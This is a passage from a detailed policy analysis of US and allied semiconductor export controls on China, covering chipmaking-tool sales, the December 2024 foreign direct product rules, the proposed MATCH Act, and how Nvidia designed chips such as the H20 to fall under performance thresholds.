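Even if it were in force, a rule based on ownership would miss many related companies. The United States listed PXW, a chipmaker in Huawei's network, in December 2022. According to the Select Committee, PXW belongs to an investment company of the Shenzhen city government, which also owns two other chipmakers, SwaySure and PST. The United States did not list those two until December 2024, so for two years they could buy American machines that PXW could not. The new rule would cover PXW's subsidiaries, but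 it would not cover SwaySure or PST unless BIS listed their common owner.

Similarly, the memory maker CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but its sister company CXJD was on none of the three lists the Committee used. CXJD is a customer of all five toolmakers.

This gap matters most to American toolmakers, because a listed Chinese company can usually buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron under its own name. The Committee wants to restrict every affiliate of a listed fab, even if the listed firm owns less than half of it. It also warns that Chinese companies with no formal ownership link can help each other evade controls, which is one reason it prefers country-wide controls.

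### What the five toolmakers sold

The best evidence on how much these gaps mattered comes from the Select Committee's report of October 2025. Over 11 months, its staff collected data from all five toolmakers for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The companies cooperated and could comment on the findings about them. The Committee assumed the companies' figures were accurate.

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' combined revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

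Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' annual sales to restricted buyers, meaning those on at least one of three US lists at the time of sale, fell 56 percent to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such buyers more than tripled over the same period, and in 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion.

The results change if the count includes companies that the United States restricted only later. The table leaves out Applied Materials, which supplied its data on a different basis.

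| Toolmakers | Share of 2024 worldwide revenue from buyers already restricted at the time of sale | Share from all buyers restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KLA and Lam Research | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

The two pairs of companies depended almost equally on the wider group of buyers. But nearly all of the American pair's sales to that group went to companies that Washington had not yet restricted, compared with about half for the foreign pair. A listing evidently had a large effect on American sales and a much smaller one on foreign sales. It also often came too late to stop American companies from equipping the buyer.

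Lam is the clearest example. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to already restricted buyers fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The Committee says Lam "may have shifted" sales to substitute companies, but Lam might also have won orders from new fabs that would have bought its machines anyway.

The figures are weaker evidence of backfilling. American sales to buyers already restricted at the time fell by about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms and could have taken some of those orders. But ASML accounted for 71 percent of the foreign sales to these buyers in 2024, and it mainly sells lithography machines, which no American company makes. Some toolmakers also told the Committee that they shipped delayed Chinese orders because other customers had cut their spending in 2023.

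The report has other limits. The Committee did not look for violations, and the report does not allege that any toolmaker broke the law. A sale to a "restricted" buyer did not necessarily need a licence, since two of the three lists concern investment and links to the Chinese military. The companies' fiscal years end in different months. According to one footnote, American sales to buyers restricted at the time grew by 16 percent, but the main text gives a 56 percent fall. The fall is probably correct, because the revenue shares in the main text imply the same figure.

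### Did the allies lack the law or the will?

CSIS compared the powers that each government had in March 2025. In the table, WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Government | Goods outside the international lists | Named buyers | Intended use | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including for China alone | Entity List | WMD, and advanced chips in China | WMD, and advanced chips in China |
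| Netherlands | Yes, for all destinations | Only through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Germany | Yes, in principle for all destinations | Only through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Japan | Yes, for all destinations | List focused on WMD | Mainly WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, but unused for advanced chip technology | List based on UN sanctions | Mainly WMD | WMD |
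| Taiwan | 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Its own list | Mainly WMD | None |

The allies clearly had the legal power to control more machines. The Netherlands and Japan had already listed equipment that the Wassenaar Arrangement did not cover, and they could have added node-agnostic tools and many components in the same way. The Dutch government could also refuse licences for the special parts and software that its order already covered. These gaps stayed open mainly because governments were unwilling to close them, though the law also made doing so more burdensome. A Dutch or Japanese listing applies to exports to friendly countries too, so a broad one would create paperwork for thousands of harmless sales.

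The law was a bigger obstacle to restricting named buyers. The Netherlands and Germany would have needed sanctions, which require the agreement of every EU member state, and Japan would have had to widen its existing list.

Allied laws on services were also narrow, but BIS had got round much the same problem in 2022 by linking advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction. The allies could have tried the same argument, but CSIS says they do not consider chipmaking related to such weapons. Their unwillingness to stretch the law was therefore part of the explanation here too.

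The allies also lacked anything like the US foreign direct product rule, so a company could sometimes avoid its government's controls by producing abroad. After Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, for example, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Governments can close such gaps through negotiation. Taiwan has agreed in a trade deal with the United States to write the American rule into its own regulations, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*.

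CSIS concludes that missing legal powers cannot fully explain why the allies moved slowly. The evidence on individual gaps supports this, since a government that wanted to stop most of these sales could have gone much further under the laws it had. CSIS leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will was more to blame.

The two main sources appear to disagree about whether the Netherlands and Japan restricted particular buyers. CSIS found that no ally had imposed US-style end-user controls on Chinese chip firms, "at least not publicly". Seven months later, the Select Committee wrote that the Netherlands and Japan had some restrictions "on an end-user basis" for specified ASML and Tokyo Electron tools.

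The most likely explanation is that both governments refused licences to particular buyers without publishing a list, as in the partial revocation of ASML's licence in late 2023. Such a decision restricts a named buyer in practice but creates no public rule against that buyer. The Committee had also corresponded privately with both countries' ambassadors and reviewed company documents, so it could have learned of measures that CSIS could not see.

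ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted buyers fell somewhat in early 2025, which is consistent with such refusals. But the Committee had only a few months of data and also considered that the companies might just have delayed sales. It still agrees with CSIS on the main point that no ally had completely banned its companies from supplying tools and services to listed Chinese firms.

### The case against closing the gaps

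The Dutch government's main public objection is about sovereignty. In November 2026 it called an American bill that would force it to act "unacceptable", according to IO+, and said that it preferred to judge exports case by case. Critics of the American position also note that Washington let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. These are good reasons to object to American compulsion, but they aren't reasons to allow servicing. The Netherlands could ban servicing under its own law without giving up any sovereignty.

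Contracts are a more practical problem, because ASML's customers bought their machines expecting years of support. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign firm that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe penalties. ASML might then have to break either Chinese or American law. Just Security argues that allied governments could reduce this conflict by adopting the controls themselves, because China's new regulations target laws that foreign states apply outside their own territory. That would give ASML a better legal argument, but it might not help much if Beijing retaliated anyway.

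The companies also say they need Chinese revenue to help pay for research. ASML earned about a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or roughly €4.7 billion. IO+ reports that the service revenue at stake is usually put at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or about 3 to 4 percent of ASML's total. Dassen's higher figure probably includes lost machine sales, since few fabs would buy a machine that its maker could not maintain.

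In the past, ASML was more relaxed about losing Chinese business. In November 2022 its then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if China were excluded from growth, fabs "would be built somewhere else" and the outlook for 2030 would not change much. The Select Committee quotes this as evidence that toolmakers can do without China. The argument is reasonable for future fabs, since the world will still need the chips, but it does not apply to servicing, because new fabs elsewhere would not replace the income from maintaining machines already in China.

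Finally, there is a security argument for letting engineers stay. People who maintain a machine can see where it is, how heavily the fab uses it and perhaps what it makes. If the supplier leaves, it loses this information and its government loses a possible source. The Select Committee's own proposals depend on such access, since it wants toolmakers to inspect Chinese fabs regularly and check that machines are used only for permitted production. It also wants to keep Chinese equipment out of fabs that use American and allied tools, partly because the staff servicing it would gain access to sensitive facilities.

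This argument depends on how well the engineers report what they see. Most of them are Chinese citizens working in China, who may be unable or unwilling to tell a foreign government. If allied governments want to justify servicing on these grounds, they could license it only if the supplier reports each machine's location and use, and withdraw the licence if the customer refuses.

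## The December 2024 rule and the threat to extend American law to allies

The Biden administration spent much of 2024 asking the Netherlands and Japan to close some of these gaps. It wanted them to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from repairing restricted machines already in China, and to match new American controls, then still in draft, on more kinds of tool and on particular Chinese companies. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki reported in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (2024) that these were two parallel sets of talks.

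### The warning of July 2024

Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, visited Japan and the Netherlands to press them to expand the 2023 understanding, according to Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China*. In July Bloomberg reported, according to Quartz's summary, that American officials had told both governments that Washington might apply its foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines if they did not tighten their own controls. BIS would then have decided what ASML and Tokyo Electron could sell in China.

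By the end of the month the threat looked much weaker. RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* described a draft that extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools but exempted Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and over 30 other countries. The draft would have stopped exports from places such as Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia to about half a dozen advanced Chinese fabs. ASML's shares rose 6.5 percent on the news and Tokyo Electron's 7.4 percent. The Commerce Department said only that it was "continually assessing" its controls and remained committed to working with allies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Issue New Controls on Foreign Chip Tool Exports to China* (2024).

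In September a senior official told Bloomberg that the United States preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using the rule against allies, who considered it draconian. Some of Bloomberg's sources said the administration was confident of reaching an agreement with Japan by the end of the year.

Washington was also under pressure at home. In August two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, told the Commerce Department in a letter that unilateral controls were harming American companies for "questionable national security benefits". They urged it to use every form of leverage on the allies, and said they would support tariffs on allied tools that competed with American ones. According to Leonard and colleagues, American firms had suggested warning the allies that companies still servicing Chinese customers might face extra American licensing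 requirements. American toolmakers therefore wanted Washington either to be tougher on its allies or to stop adding controls that only American companies had to obey.

### The September licence exception

On 6 September BIS gave allies an incentive to match its controls. It required licences to export certain advanced items, including some etching machines and EUV masks, to anywhere in the world, but created an exception called "Implemented Export Controls" for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same item. An American company could ship a listed etching machine to such a country without applying for a licence, but needed one to ship it to an ally that had not yet adopted those controls.

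The Dutch government announced its controls on ASML's older immersion machines on the same day, and Japan's revised list took effect two days later, so the three governments had probably coordinated their timing. On 2 December BIS extended eligibility for the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia, according to the law firm Covington. The exception made trade among allies easier, but it gave the Dutch and Japanese little reason to stop servicing machines in China, because that business was worth far more to their companies than the reduction in paperwork.

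### Why one chip is enough

BIS issued the new rules on 2 December 2024. They took effect at once, although companies had until 31 December to comply with most of them. Alongside the controls on high-bandwidth memory, they contained two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools:

- The equipment rule covers the most sensitive tools, whoever the buyer is, if they are going to China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
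- The Footnote 5 rule covers a much wider range of tools, but only if the transaction involves one of 16 companies that BIS marked with a new footnote on the Entity List.

The older versions of the foreign direct product rule worked well for chips because every large fab contains American machines, but they worked less well for chipmaking machines made abroad. A Japanese factory that assembles etching machines doesn't necessarily use American chipmaking tools, and may design its products without American technology.

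BIS solved this by looking at what the machine contains. Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10 million etching machine from Japanese parts, except for a $5 control chip bought from a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry made the chip with an American deposition machine, so the chip is a product of American technology. The etching machine contains the chip, so the whole machine now falls under American jurisdiction.

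Under the de minimis rule, the machine would have needed more than $2.5 million of controlled American parts to be covered. The new test has no minimum. It counts packaging and testing as part of making a chip, so one American testing tool is enough to meet it, even if the foundry made the wafer without American tools. Covington describes this as a new approach for foreign direct product rules because it depends on how a component was made, possibly several companies back in the supply chain.

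The test applies only to components made outside the United States, so it could have missed a machine with an American-made chip. BIS therefore also cut the de minimis threshold to zero for the same tools if they contain such a chip.

A toolmaker can in theory show that none of the chips in its machines were made with American technology. BIS made this hard by adding a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter has to resolve before shipping. BIS had concluded from supply chain data that American tools were so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip was made with at least one. Because a modern chipmaking machine can hardly work without chips, the United States had in practice claimed jurisdiction over every machine on the two lists, wherever it was made.

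### The 140 additions and the sixteen marked companies

In a companion rule, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 entries to the list under China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The entries outside China are probably foreign branches of Chinese companies. Some additions were meant to hold back advanced chip production and others Chinese toolmakers. Exporters had been struggling to work out which customers the end-use control covered, and had asked BIS to name the advanced fabs.

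Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts nine new entries and seven existing ones with a Footnote 5 designation. They include the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, PXW and SwaySure from Huawei's network, and affiliates of SMIC.

The Footnote 5 rule mattered because it dealt with node-agnostic tools, which the allies had mostly left alone. BIS divided them into two new categories:

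- 3B993 covers equipment that enables advanced production but also has legitimate uses for older chips. ASML's older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, moved here.
- 3B994 is a broad category for equipment designed for volume production.

BIS decided that these tools did not justify a licence requirement for every buyer in China, so it required one mainly for the marked companies. The rule also applies if the tool will go into equipment that a marked company makes, buys or orders, which stops the company from having a supplier buy the tool for it.

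The December package also closed some smaller gaps and narrowed one that BIS had left in 2022 by treating each building as a separate fab. Under another new red flag, exporters had to treat two physically connected buildings as a single advanced fab if one made advanced chips, unless they could show that the other did not. Exporters also had to be suspicious of a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlapped with those of a listed company.

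BIS was more lenient with one listed fab that was not making advanced chips. Suppliers could send it older equipment without a licence if they notified BIS 45 days in advance, reported each installation and confirmed every year that the fab had not started advanced production. BIS expected 306 such notifications a year for this one fab.

### The same tool from three places

Whether a foreign company needed an American licence depended on where it shipped from. BIS listed 33 exempt countries: every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland.

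The table compares sales of the same machine from three places. In each case, the machine contains a chip made with American tools, American parts make up less than 25 percent of its value, and no US person helps with the sale. The table also includes a Taiwanese company for comparison.

| Shipper | Tool under the equipment rule, to any Chinese buyer | 3B993 tool, to a marked company | 3B994 tool, to a marked company |
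|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | No American licence | No American licence | No American licence |
| South Korean company in South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No American licence |
| Japanese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence | No American licence |
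| Taiwanese company in Taiwan | Licence, unless Taiwan has equivalent controls | Licence | Licence |

A Japanese company needs no American licence to ship a cobalt-deposition machine from Japan, but it does need a Japanese one if the machine is on METI's list. A South Korean company shipping the same machine from South Korea needs an American licence because South Korea is not among the 33 exempt countries.

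The Malaysian case is more surprising because the owner is Japanese, but the equipment rule's exemption depends on where the company that ships the machine is located. Japan's controls apply to exports from Japan, so without that condition a Japanese toolmaker might have avoided them by building the machine in Malaysia. It can still send the machine to Japan and export it from there, but then it has to ask METI for permission.

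The Footnote 5 rule does take the owner into account. On the most natural reading, the Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence only for 3B993 tools, because its parent is in an exempt country, while the Taiwanese company needs one for almost any chipmaking machine. The exemption also does not apply inside China. A Japanese company that keeps 3B993 tools in a Shanghai warehouse needs an American licence to pass one to a marked company, unless that company was the intended user when the tool left Japan.

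These differences could have created a new backfilling problem, with Japanese suppliers taking business away from South Korean and Taiwanese ones. BIS anticipated this and will judge applications under the Footnote 5 rule case by case if an equivalent foreign tool is available without a licence, unless a company's Entity List entry provides otherwise. A South Korean supplier can therefore argue that denying it a licence would only help a Japanese competitor.

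### Exemption as a bargaining method

The United States had used exemptions in much the same way against Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States used a new foreign direct product rule to extend its export controls to many foreign-made goods bound for Russia. BIS exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls of their own, starting with the EU members, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea was not on the first list but joined it in March after promising similar controls.

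This gives governments a reason to adopt the controls themselves, because their own officials then decide on licences instead of BIS, and their companies deal with one licensing system. BIS had tried this approach on a smaller scale in 2023 with ASML's two older immersion machines, and within a year the Dutch had put both on their own control list.

The Russian model, however, worked under unusually good conditions. The allies had agreed on the aim and were imposing their own sanctions, so the exemption mainly reflected a decision they had already made. On China, the allies disagreed about both the aim and the cost.

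If the December rule was meant to put pressure on ASML and Tokyo Electron, it also attached its condition to the wrong countries. Countries outside the 33 are exempt from the equipment rule only if they have equivalent controls, which BIS defines strictly as listing the tool and applying the same licensing policy as the United States. The 33 are exempt without doing either. Japan is one of them, so it is exempt even though it decides case by case. South Korea might not be exempt even if it adopted exactly the same rules as Japan.

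BIS justified the list by noting that the 33 countries belonged to export control regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and had the authority to control the most important tools. That doesn't fully explain why South Korea was left out. It is also a Wassenaar member and had widened its legal powers that August, though it had not yet used them for advanced chip technology. Iceland and Latvia are exempt even though they have little chipmaking equipment industry to control.

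A better explanation is that Washington was unwilling to fight publicly with the Netherlands and Japan. It applied the rule to governments less able to resist and only warned the two most important suppliers. Their exemption is part of an American regulation, so BIS could in principle end it for either country without a new law.

The Netherlands and Japan both proposed or adopted longer control lists in January 2025, and both lists included the upgrades for immersion machines that the American rules had controlled in December. This suggests that the American warning worked, although both countries had also updated their lists in 2024 before the rule existed. The United States got much less on servicing. Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that the Dutch government was planning some restrictions, but ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines in China in 2026.

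### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would give allies a fixed period to match American controls. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to their companies. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, describes this as closing the "allied gap".

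Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill's two main controls. The first would ban sales of certain "chokepoint" equipment to anyone in China. The original bill named immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures, but an amendment dropped the etching tools. The second would cover every facility of five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Their suppliers would face a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and servicing.

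If SMIC wants an NXT:1980i for a building that makes only 28 nm chips, ASML today applies for a Dutch licence, which the Dutch government might grant. Under the bill, either the Dutch or the American government would have to refuse. SMIC would also lose ASML's help with the immersion machines it already has. An unlisted Chinese company making car chips would lose access to new immersion machines too, but could still buy many other foreign tools.

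According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate bill allows 150 days after enactment and a conditional extension of up to 90 more. Commerce would then have to act if diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially undermine national security. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill, the House version allows 240 days and forbids the government to use its waiver to accept weaker allied rules. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the basic Senate deadline, or until 28 August under the House version or with the full Senate extension.

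ChinaTalk points out that the bill would also write existing tool controls into law, so no administration could remove them on its own. This matters to the sponsors because the Trump administration has been reluctant to tighten chip controls and has considered loosening some.

### The case for a deadline

The sponsors argue that China is using machines from allied countries to build a military and an AI industry that threaten the allies too. They also argue that controls on individual fabs are easy to evade. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers want to stop the five companies from buying equipment for older factories and moving it to advanced ones. Covering every facility would solve that problem, but it would also block many sales of equipment for making ordinary chips.

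They also want fairer competition. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, promised a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. He told a Dutch newspaper that China would eventually use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market, IO+ reported.

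The strongest evidence for the bill is the number of machines China has bought. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a December 2026 analysis, cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors. Existing controls have evidently not stopped the build-up, but many of these machines make older chips, and the total does not show how many the bill would have blocked.

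### Dutch, Japanese and industry objections

The Dutch government objects to the bill mainly on grounds of sovereignty. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill. The lower house of the Dutch parliament also wants to stop it, according to Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*.

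The European Commission supports the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them on each other, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. He reportedly asked EU ministers privately to be discreet about the bill to avoid a backlash in Washington. German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf would lose business along with ASML.

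Japanese companies have at least as much at stake commercially. China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a larger share of Tokyo Electron's, according to the Hindustan Times. Under the bill, Nikon would lose the Chinese market for its immersion machines. The public campaign against the bill has nevertheless been mainly Dutch and European.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. However, ASML was still selling and servicing machines in China during that growth, so letting it continue would not necessarily prevent competition.

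Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran cited by the Hindustan Times, argues that if ASML had to leave China, a Chinese lithography company could hire its local staff, take its machines apart and collect their data. Chinese companies can already do some of this, but a fab has less reason to let anyone dismantle a machine that ASML is maintaining.

The ban could also raise the price of ordinary electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Chipmakers also use these machines to make older memory chips, which were in short supply in late 2026.

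amuse on X makes the tactical argument that Trump already has enough leverage and that Congress would weaken him by deciding in advance what he may accept from an ally. Current law asks the president to seek matching allied controls only "to the extent possible", which lets him accept weaker controls in exchange for something else.

This is a reasonable objection to the House version in particular, but having less discretion can also help a negotiator. The allies have had good reason to doubt the threat since July 2024, because Washington exempted them before they had agreed to its main demands. According to Digi24, European governments spent months hoping that Trump's more pragmatic approach would stop the bill. A deadline set by Congress would be much harder to wait out. But if the allies still refused, the Commerce Department would have to start a dispute with them even if a compromise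 were close.

ASML would probably have to obey in that case, since it makes components in the United States and needs American parts. The Dutch government would have more freedom than ASML, but its main options would be to adopt the controls itself or to retaliate against an ally.

### The annual defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to BillTrack50. The sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that almost always passes. In July Senator Banks's office circulated a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's package of amendments would include it. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees called for it to be included, and on 25 November the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told Zhang that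 it expected to succeed.

A scandal at Nvidia in late 2026 increased bipartisan support for restricting technology sales to China. When European officials complained, the White House replied that the bill had come from Congress and that the administration had not wanted it. Ricketts refused to change the bill to protect European industry.

In early December, Congress had not yet decided whether to include the MATCH Act in the final defence bill, or which version to use. It was due to vote before the holidays. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

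## Why the rules were revised every year, and whether they had to be

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its chip and tool controls in October 2023, a year after introducing them, and again in December 2024. The repeated revision was deliberate. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in October 2023 that companies should expect updates at least once a year. BIS promised regular reviews, particularly of numerical limits that "over time may need to be reevaluated".

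The usual argument for revising controls so often is that a fixed control becomes less effective over time. Technology moves past the limit, sellers design products to fall just below it, buyers use new company names and supply routes, and local suppliers develop substitutes. All four happened to some extent, but only some of them justified tighter rules.

### Chips designed to pass the test

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 barely met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by slightly lowering either number.

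In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, which kept the A100's processing power but lowered the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100. The version for China, the H800, had a processing-power score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

Slower links make it harder to train a large model on many chips, but the H800 was still very useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched leading American models in January 2025, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

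In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. It kept the processing score, now called "total processing performance", but defined it more clearly, because companies had complained that the industry did not agree on what counted as an "operation". It also added a second measure, to stop buyers from combining many small chips to replace one large one:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

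For data-centre chips going to China, the limits worked as follows:

- BIS would normally refuse a licence if performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and density was at least 5.92.
- Below those limits, the seller had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection if performance was at least 2,400 and density at least 1.6, or if performance was at least 1,600 and density at least 3.2.
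- Anything weaker needed neither a licence nor a notification under these limits.

If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a performance of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 6.0, so BIS would normally refuse to license its export. Splitting the A100 into four would give chips of 1,248 each, which falls below the limits, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips to get the same total performance.

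The table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, using the company's specifications.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed, GB per second | Area, mm² | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
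| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, 32 points below the lower performance limit. Because Nvidia kept the H100's large chip area while removing most of its processing power, the H20's performance density (its score divided by its chip area) also stayed below 3.2.

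BIS could have avoided the problem of the A800 and H800 by testing only processing power in October 2022, since both chips would then have needed licences from the start. The H20 is a harder case, because any numerical limit leaves some chip just below it, and that chip may still be useful. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. But it has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, more than the standard H100, and memory speed is often the main constraint when a finished model generates text. The 2023 limits did not cover memory, so Nvidia could sell a chip that was good for running models even though it was poor for training them.

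In December 2023 Raimondo warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it let China do AI, she would put it under export controls the very next day. But the H20 stayed on sale in China until April 2025.

### When technology moves past the limit

A fixed limit does not weaken just because chips improve. If China can buy nothing above 4,800 while the best American chips go from 16,000 to 50,000, the American lead grows. But ordinary products eventually exceed the limit too.

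The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, is one example. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calculates its performance as 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285. This put it under the October 2023 rule, and Nvidia made a slightly weaker version, the 4090D, for China. BIS exempted chips below 4,800 that were not for data centres, to keep the controls from spreading to more and more consumer products. Improving hardware was therefore mostly a reason to relax the rules.

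Software has the opposite effect, because it lets developers do more with a permitted chip. An A100 performs 156 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers but 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so a model that tolerates the shorter numbers can run up to four times as fast. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Tencent used shorter numbers, divided the model's data across many chips, and chose a design that activates only part of the model at a time.

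It goes too far to conclude that controls based on hardware limits are futile. The H20 has been credited with three-quarters of the H100's performance, but on the rule's own measure it has less than a sixth. American developers can also use the same software techniques as Chinese developers, on better chips. Software gains are a serious problem if the goal is to keep China below a fixed level of AI capability, since any limit on chips will eventually be too loose. They are a smaller problem if the goal is to preserve a lead.

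### New names and new routes

Chips are much easier to smuggle than the machines that make them. CSIS notes that chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and difficult to install, while factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them inside other equipment. Some buyers lie about who they are. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to obtain 2 million dies from TSMC, enough for a million of its two-die AI processors. A toolmaking executive quoted in CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* described Chinese customers that changed their names from one quarter to the next.

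In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China and Macau. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* counts 43 added countries. BIS would normally approve sales to most of them, so a Saudi company could expect to get a licence. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence wherever the chips were going, and BIS would normally refuse it, even for a subsidiary in Germany.

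Singapore and Malaysia were outside this area, and both later became important in diversion cases. Singapore charged three men with deceiving Dell and Supermicro to obtain $390 million of servers, which reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips and were then sent to Malaysia. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened that investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

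The Biden administration responded with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It exempted 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as offering access to American technology in return for security measures.

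This would have made diversion through a third country harder, but it also treated many friendly countries as risks. Only 10 of the 27 EU members were among the 18 allies. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would withdraw the rule, and BIS never enforced it.

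Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 percent, The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports. Lowering the limits on chip exports to China would not have stopped these rentals.

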